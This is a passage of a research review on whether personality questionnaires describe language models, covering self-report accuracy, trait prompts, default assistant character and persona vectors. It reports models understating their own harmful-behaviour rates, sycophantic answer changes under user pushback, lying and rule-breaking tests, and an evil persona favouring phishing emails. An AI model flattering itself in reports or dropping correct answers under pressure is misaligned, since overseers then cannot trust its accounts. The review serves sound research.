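
Human traits may be the wrong terms for describing models. Contreras tested this by comparing 25 models' answers about their own habits with 2,500 of their responses to ordinary requests. Three language models judged all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. People and the judging models agreed fairly well about which models had which habits, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings (upper confidence limit 0.18). For instance, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded.

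The best result was for wordiness, at 0.40, but this figure is uncertain because it is based on only 25 models. Self-reported wordiness correlated only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

Contreras compared models with one another, which avoids the problem of random variation between runs. Kocielnik and colleagues claim that differences between models' self-reports correspond to differences in their behavior, which would make questionnaires useful for choosing a model. Contreras tested more than twice as many models, using questions written for language models, and found little sign of this correspondence.

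The most direct approach is to ask a model how often it will do something instead of asking about its traits. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this with nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used nine behavioral tests, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. Each model predicted its own rate in each situation, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer in each school subject. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

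| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Models can predict with some accuracy how AI assistants behave, but they can predict very little about how their own behavior differs from that of other assistants. The leading models were no better at this than the smaller ones. The one reliable effect of asking about "you" was that models predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Default personality profiles show the same flattering tendency.

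*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly more favorable figure. The study recorded how models carried out 86 everyday tasks and classified 23 habits, such as whether a model states its assumptions or suggests next steps. When 14 of the models described their own habits in a multiple-choice questionnaire, they picked their most common behavior 50.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did so 69.6 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 34.8 percent. However, random guessing is an easy standard to beat. A model might do just as well by describing a typical assistant, and the study does not control for this.

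### Trait prompts that do change behavior

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* provides evidence that trait prompts affect more than questionnaire answers, though the evidence so far might suggest otherwise. The researchers took the adjective lists of Serapio-García and colleagues, added "extremely" before each word, and placed the description in the system prompt. They then gave standard tests of knowledge, truthfulness and ethics to five models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

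The table compares high and low conscientiousness, averaged over variations in tone, word order, closing instruction and temperature.

| Test | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), percent correct | 86.2 | 82.2 |
| Resisting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), percent correct | 79.9 | 66.5 |
| Everyday moral judgments (ETHICS), percent correct | 69.2 | 54.9 |
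| Changing an answer when the user rejects it, percent of cases | 29.3 | 76.1 |

The size of the drop in general knowledge is uncertain, because a worked calculation in the same paper gives 84.6 and 70.0 percent for what seems to be the same comparison. The other effects are large. Combining low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered GPT-4.1's score for everyday moral judgments by 26.4 percentage points, but its general knowledge score by less than 3 points.

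The prompt explains much of this without assuming a trait. The description of low conscientiousness includes "extremely careless", "extremely negligent" and "extremely unsure". A model told to be careless may give careless answers because it is following the instruction, and one told to be unsure may back down when a user objects for the same reason. The researchers themselves say the models may have underperformed without being any less able.

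These results don't contradict the weak effects in *The Personality Illusion*, which assigned different traits, compared each persona with the model's default, and tested sycophancy on moral dilemmas with no right answer. The larger effects come from comparing two extremes on questions where wrong answers are easy to count.

### Why the score does not forecast the effect

A prompt can change both a model's questionnaire score and its behavior, but the score may not predict how the behavior changes. A prompt for high neuroticism raised the neuroticism scores of two models to similar levels, from 2.47 to 4.87 for GPT-4.1 and from 2.66 to 4.80 for Llama 3 70B. But Llama's score for everyday moral judgments fell by 10.5 percentage points, while the effect on GPT-4.1 was much smaller.

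The effect of one prompt also varies between behaviors. When Song and colleagues instructed Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest form of each habit, heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5 to 98.4 percent of cases. Citing sources throughout an answer rose only from 4.1 to 6.6 percent, although the instruction was just as explicit. A questionnaire shows that the model has understood the description, but not which behaviors are easy to change.

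In the work of Serapio-García and colleagues, questionnaire scores agreed with the models' status updates because both followed the prompt. If the researcher holds the prompt constant, that shared cause no longer varies, and the remaining differences in the score are mostly noise.

The third premise therefore fails for the default Big Five scores in these experiments, which predicted behavior at or near chance. It holds in a limited form for questions about a specific action, since the answers still predicted honesty in a separate conversation. When a prompt assigns a trait, the developer already knows the level it names, so the questionnaire adds little to a forecast of behavior. To find out what "extremely careless" does to a model, a developer has to run the model on the task with that prompt.

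## What the score describes: the model, its default character, the assigned role or the prompt

The fourth premise in the argument for measurement is that a score describes something definite. A human respondent's score describes the person, but a language model's score could describe any of four things. The table illustrates them with an extraversion score of 4.5 out of 5.

| What has the trait | What the score would mean | Evidence that would support this | Prompts that could measure it |
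|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model as a whole | The model tends to write like an extravert whatever the prompt | Similar scores across roles, languages and formats | A large and varied set, with and without roles |
| The default assistant, the character a chat model shows when the prompt assigns no role | The assistant describes itself as outgoing | Similar scores across sessions and no-role prompts, and behavior to match | No-role prompts in new sessions, averaged over many wordings |
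| The assigned role | The model portrays this character as outgoing | Scores that follow the description, or agree with people's ratings of the character | Role-based prompts in several wordings |
| One model paired with one prompt | This model gives these answers to this exact prompt | The same answers when the researcher repeats the prompt | Any single prompt |

### Why the comparison with people breaks down

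A psychologist who rewords an item is still testing the same person, and can treat a change in the score as a fault in the test:

Score = trait + effect of the wording + random error

The prompt helps create the character that a language model answers as, so rewording it may change the trait itself as well as how accurately the trait is measured. If an extraversion score rises from 3.2 to 4.1 after a researcher rewords the prompt, the score alone doesn't show whether the researcher mismeasured the same character or accurately measured a different one. Leaving out the role doesn't solve this problem, because the model still has to answer as some character.

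Part of the character can even be stored in the intermediate results that a model keeps for each token of a conversation and reuses for later tokens. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) took a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to present itself as a conscious being. They altered the stored results for the model's own earlier turns but left the text and the model's parameters unchanged. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered version called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered version called itself a "language model" every time. They describe the result as preliminary, and it comes from one conversation with one model.

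### An introvert and an extravert in the same minute

Serapio-García and colleagues use prompts that name a trait, and these can make the same model score as an introvert and as an extravert within a minute. The two scores contradict each other if they describe the model as a whole, but not if they describe the role it was assigned, just as an actor can play a shy character and then a loud one.

Averaging scores over roles does not make them a description of the whole model. If half the prompts assign an introverted role and half an extraverted one, any model that follows instructions well will average about 3. But a tendency that persists across roles can be attributed to the whole model. Gemma 2, for example, does not agree that it insults people even when told to be disagreeable.

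Scores can also differ greatly between languages when the prompt assigns no role. In *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (2024) gave GPT-3 a ten-item Big Five questionnaire in nine languages. On a scale from 1 to 7, its agreeableness averaged 6.13 in English, 3.95 in French and 3.17 in Spanish. They conclude that the model has no consistent core personality, and suggest asking how many personalities it has instead of who it is.

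The paper's figures for other traits differ less between languages. Conscientiousness was 6.21 in English, 6.27 in French and 6.29 in Spanish, which is hard to explain if each language has its own personality. The questionnaire has only two items per trait, so the translation of one item could account for much of the gap in agreeableness. The gap is still a problem for anyone who reports GPT-3's agreeableness from English prompts alone.

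### A model with no default character

Without assistant training, a base model may have no default character for a score to describe. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, the scores of the base model GPT-NeoX-20B describe how it reacted to the answer format. It chose "very accurate" for 98.9 percent of about a thousand items. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, its openness score fell from 3.38 to 2.62 and its neuroticism score from 3.60 to 2.38. Each pair of scores adds up to almost exactly 6, as it would if the model kept choosing option A after its meaning changed from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate".

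A base model can take on a character from its prompt. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method that put fourteen example conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. This few-shot prompt produced a rudimentary assistant without further training, but the character depended on the examples.

Scores from base models can be useful even if the models have no character of their own, because a difference between two models' scores can reflect differences in their training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave base models the TRAIT scenarios in six formats to see how different training texts affected the models.

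### The assistant, and the instruction to answer "as yourself"

Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author who can write many characters. They say a model learns from its training text to imitate all kinds of people and fictional characters, and assistant training then refines one character, the Assistant. They argue that we can sensibly attribute traits to the Assistant even if it is a mistake to attribute them to the model, just as readers can discuss the motives of someone in a novel. If they are right, a prompt such as "Respond as yourself" is a request for the Assistant to describe itself.

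In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They did the same with no system prompt and with neutral ones, including "Respond as yourself". The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant, and their positions along this dimension were nearly the same in all three models.

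The default activations were also close to those for traits such as "calm" and "conscientious" in Gemma and "patient" and "diplomatic" in Llama. This fits the flattering profile that chat models give in questionnaires, and suggests that the profile reflects more than the wording of the items. But the study averaged over all the neutral prompts, so it does not show whether "Respond as yourself" and an empty system prompt produce the same character.

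Training experiments also support the idea of a default character. In *The Personality Illusion*, assistant training raised models' scores for openness and agreeableness and lowered their scores for neuroticism. *More Than Just Style* (2026) trained models to prefer either "feeling" or "thinking", two opposed categories in the Myers-Briggs questionnaire. Before this training, one model chose the feeling option 63.0 percent of the time. With no personality prompt, the version trained towards feeling chose it 82.6 percent of the time, and the version trained towards thinking chose it 39.1 percent of the time. Prompts moved the original model further, to 93.5 percent with a feeling prompt and 8.7 percent with a thinking prompt. Training can therefore build a default character into the parameters, but a role in the prompt can have a larger effect on the answers.

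Other evidence suggests that the character a model shows in questionnaires differs somewhat from the one that answers ordinary requests. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared four models before and after assistant training. The average correlation between their questionnaire profiles and the traits in their everyday responses fell from 0.53 to 0.28. The correlation did not rise for any of the four models, though the sample is very small.

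The default character can also change during a conversation. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their default assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in how assistant-like the next response was. The researchers conclude that this message affects the response more than how assistant-like the model was before it, although the message also reflects the conversation so far. A questionnaire item is a bounded task, which tends to keep a model in its default character, but it also asks the model about itself, which can move it away. A score from a new session may therefore not apply to the same assistant later in an emotional conversation.

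A model that is assigned a role sometimes keeps its default assistant character. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it answered "Qwen". Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles from deeper personas for this reason. They cite work in which an assistant playing the Harry Potter villain Voldemort refused harmful requests, while a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort character did not. A score from a role-based prompt may therefore reflect both the role and the assistant playing it.

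### When the options change from numbers to letters

Suppose a model scores 3.2 for extraversion when the answer options are labeled with numbers and 4.1 when they are labeled with letters, although neither set of labels describes a different person. A researcher can treat the difference as an error in measuring the assistant, or can treat each score as describing only that model with that prompt. Averaging scores over many labels helps to decide between these interpretations. If the averages differ reliably between models and match the models' behavior, it is reasonable to treat the scores as measurements of one trait, with some error. If not, the scores support only the second interpretation.

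*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) takes a position close to the pairing view. It concludes that a model's traits are volatile and come from the context, and it calls for a "distributed" theory of personality. This is a fair description of the unstable scores, but it drops the requirement that a trait be a lasting tendency.

In a stronger, philosophical version of this view, the individual is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin consider this one of the three strongest candidates for where a mind might be, because a model carries plans and other internal states forward as it writes. For instance, researchers found that Claude had represented the rhyme word "rabbit" before it began the line that ended with it. The other two candidates are a persona within one conversation and the mechanisms that produce the same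 persona in every conversation, and only those mechanisms could have a trait that lasts beyond a single conversation.

### Perceived, synthetic and real personality

Some researchers make claims only about how a model appears to others. Caron and Srivastava put "perceived personality traits" in their title, and *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) argues that people may perceive a model as having traits if its text imitates them. This is the most cautious position, but it should be tested with ratings by readers and users rather than a questionnaire that the model answers about itself.

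Serapio-García and colleagues instead call the traits "synthetic", as does *Extroversion or Introversion?* (2024). The word distinguishes a model's personality from a human one but doesn't specify what has that personality. Serapio-García and colleagues refer both to traits "embedded in these models" and to personality "in LLM outputs", which are different claims. Ye and colleagues report that researchers consider personality a meaningful concept for models because it influences their output and their interactions with users. That reasoning depends on the third premise, which did not hold for default Big Five scores.

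The paper that introduced the Machine Personality Inventory went further and, as quoted by Romero and colleagues, claimed the first evidence for "the existence of personality in pretrained language models". Even if personality does not require a mind, it requires a pattern that belongs to the model, and a single prompt format cannot establish one.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends a different kind of realism, arguing that characters can have minds, which emerge as a user and one or more models interact. It takes no position on whether they are conscious. On this view, a personality could be real without belonging to any particular model. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* answers "We Don't Know!" because its researchers do not think human self-assessment tests can settle the question.

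### Different claims need different evidence

*From Prompts to Constructs*, a review by the psychologist Zhicheng Lin, offers a way to sort these claims. Its dual-validity framework combines psychometrics, which is used to establish what a score means, with causal inference, which is used to establish whether a change in the experiment produced a change in the result. The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. The examples in this table apply the framework to personality.

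| Type of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a useful tool | It can label people's essays as extraverted or introverted | Accuracy against known answers, and similar results when the prompt changes |
| The model behaves in a certain way | The assistant is extraverted | Reliable scores, evidence that they measure extraversion, and control of the testing conditions |
| The model simulates people | Its characters answer as human extraverts do | All of the above, plus a match with human answers that survives changes of format |
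| The model explains human thinking | It shows how extraversion works in people | All of the above, plus evidence that its internal processes resemble human ones in the relevant way |

Experiments that assign a trait give strong evidence that the prompt changes the score, since adding "You are extraverted" clearly raises it. But the higher score may measure extraversion, skill at portraying it or obedience to the instruction. Lin also draws on a strict theory of validity, which requires that the attribute exist in the test subject and that changes in it cause changes in the score. A model may agree that it worries about the future, for instance, but human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and experience of time, which nobody has established in language models.

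Lin therefore recommends computational analogs, which keep a concept's role in explaining behavior without assuming human mechanisms. An analog of conscientiousness might be well-organized responses that keep to a goal. The framework leaves open whether a claim is about the assistant, a role or the whole model, so researchers still have to specify which.

### Looking for the trait inside the model

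If answers depend so much on the prompt, researchers might do better to measure traits from the model's activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025. It uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen's team prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference between the activations. The main vectors were for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), which are not Big Five traits. According to Marks and colleagues, adding such a vector produces the corresponding behavior, and system prompts, example answers and training data can all shift a model along it.

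This is better causal evidence than a questionnaire, but it does not show that the trait belongs to the model as a whole. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study of a direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers. It was strongly active for creative writing when the model was the default assistant, and for writing a phishing email when the model had adopted an evil persona. The same direction therefore tracked the preferences of whichever character was active.

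Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turned persona vectors into a Big Five test. For each trait, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers a set of questions under a prompt that promotes the trait, one that discourages it and a neutral one.
2. Another language model rates the first two sets of answers from 0 to 100.
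3. The researchers average the activations for each prompt and draw a line from the low-trait average to the high-trait average.
4. They find the point on the line closest to the neutral average. Its position is the weight, which is 0 at the low end and 1 at the high end.

Trait score = low rating + weight × (high rating − low rating)

If the low rating is 10, the high rating is 90 and the weight is 0.6, the score is 10 + 0.6 × 80 = 58. The table shows scores for Qwen 2.5 7B. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across ten sets of reworded or alternative questions. The researchers put the questionnaire scores on the same scale from 0 to 100.

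| Trait | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Rated free-text answers | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 82.5 (6.4) | 87.5 (3.7) | 82.5 (1.1) | 83.6 (0.8) |
| Conscientiousness | 60.0 (7.2) | 72.9 (5.3) | 90.5 (2.5) | 87.6 (0.7) |
| Extraversion | 47.5 (10.5) | 66.7 (12.8) | 58.8 (15.3) | 42.9 (2.5) |
| Agreeableness | 75.0 (5.9) | 88.5 (4.2) | 93.3 (0.7) | 93.4 (0.7) |
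| Neuroticism | 45.0 (18.1) | 38.5 (9.0) | 28.8 (2.9) | 36.5 (0.8) |

The activation scores varied least for every trait, though for agreeableness they varied almost as much as the rated answers. The methods also give different results for the traits themselves. Qwen is slightly introverted according to its activations but fairly extraverted according to the 120-item questionnaire, and a small standard deviation does not show which result is right.

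Both ends of Ma and colleagues' scale come from roles, although they present their method as a way to get past role-play and measure a model's internal properties. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also builds its scale from roles, by having Llama 3.3 70B answer a questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. Both methods show where the default assistant lies between characters that the same model plays. Ma and colleagues' stability test changed the questions or the high- and low-trait instructions and kept everything else fixed, apparently including the neutral prompt, which determines whose trait the method measures.

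The researchers acknowledge that the rating model affects the absolute scores, that the neutral activations may not lie near the line, and that they tested only a few small open models. They did not test whether the scores predict behavior. The method gives a more consistent measure of the character that the neutral prompt produces, but does not yet show that the character persists under other prompts.

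Lu and colleagues come closer to identifying something with lasting tendencies, because they linked an internal measurement to later behavior. The further a model had moved from the assistant character in one turn, the more often it gave a harmful response in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Keeping the activations within the assistant's normal range reduced harmful responses to prompts with malicious personas by nearly 60 percent, with no loss of ability on standard tests. But they measured how closely the model's current character resembles the assistant, not how extraverted or agreeable the assistant is.
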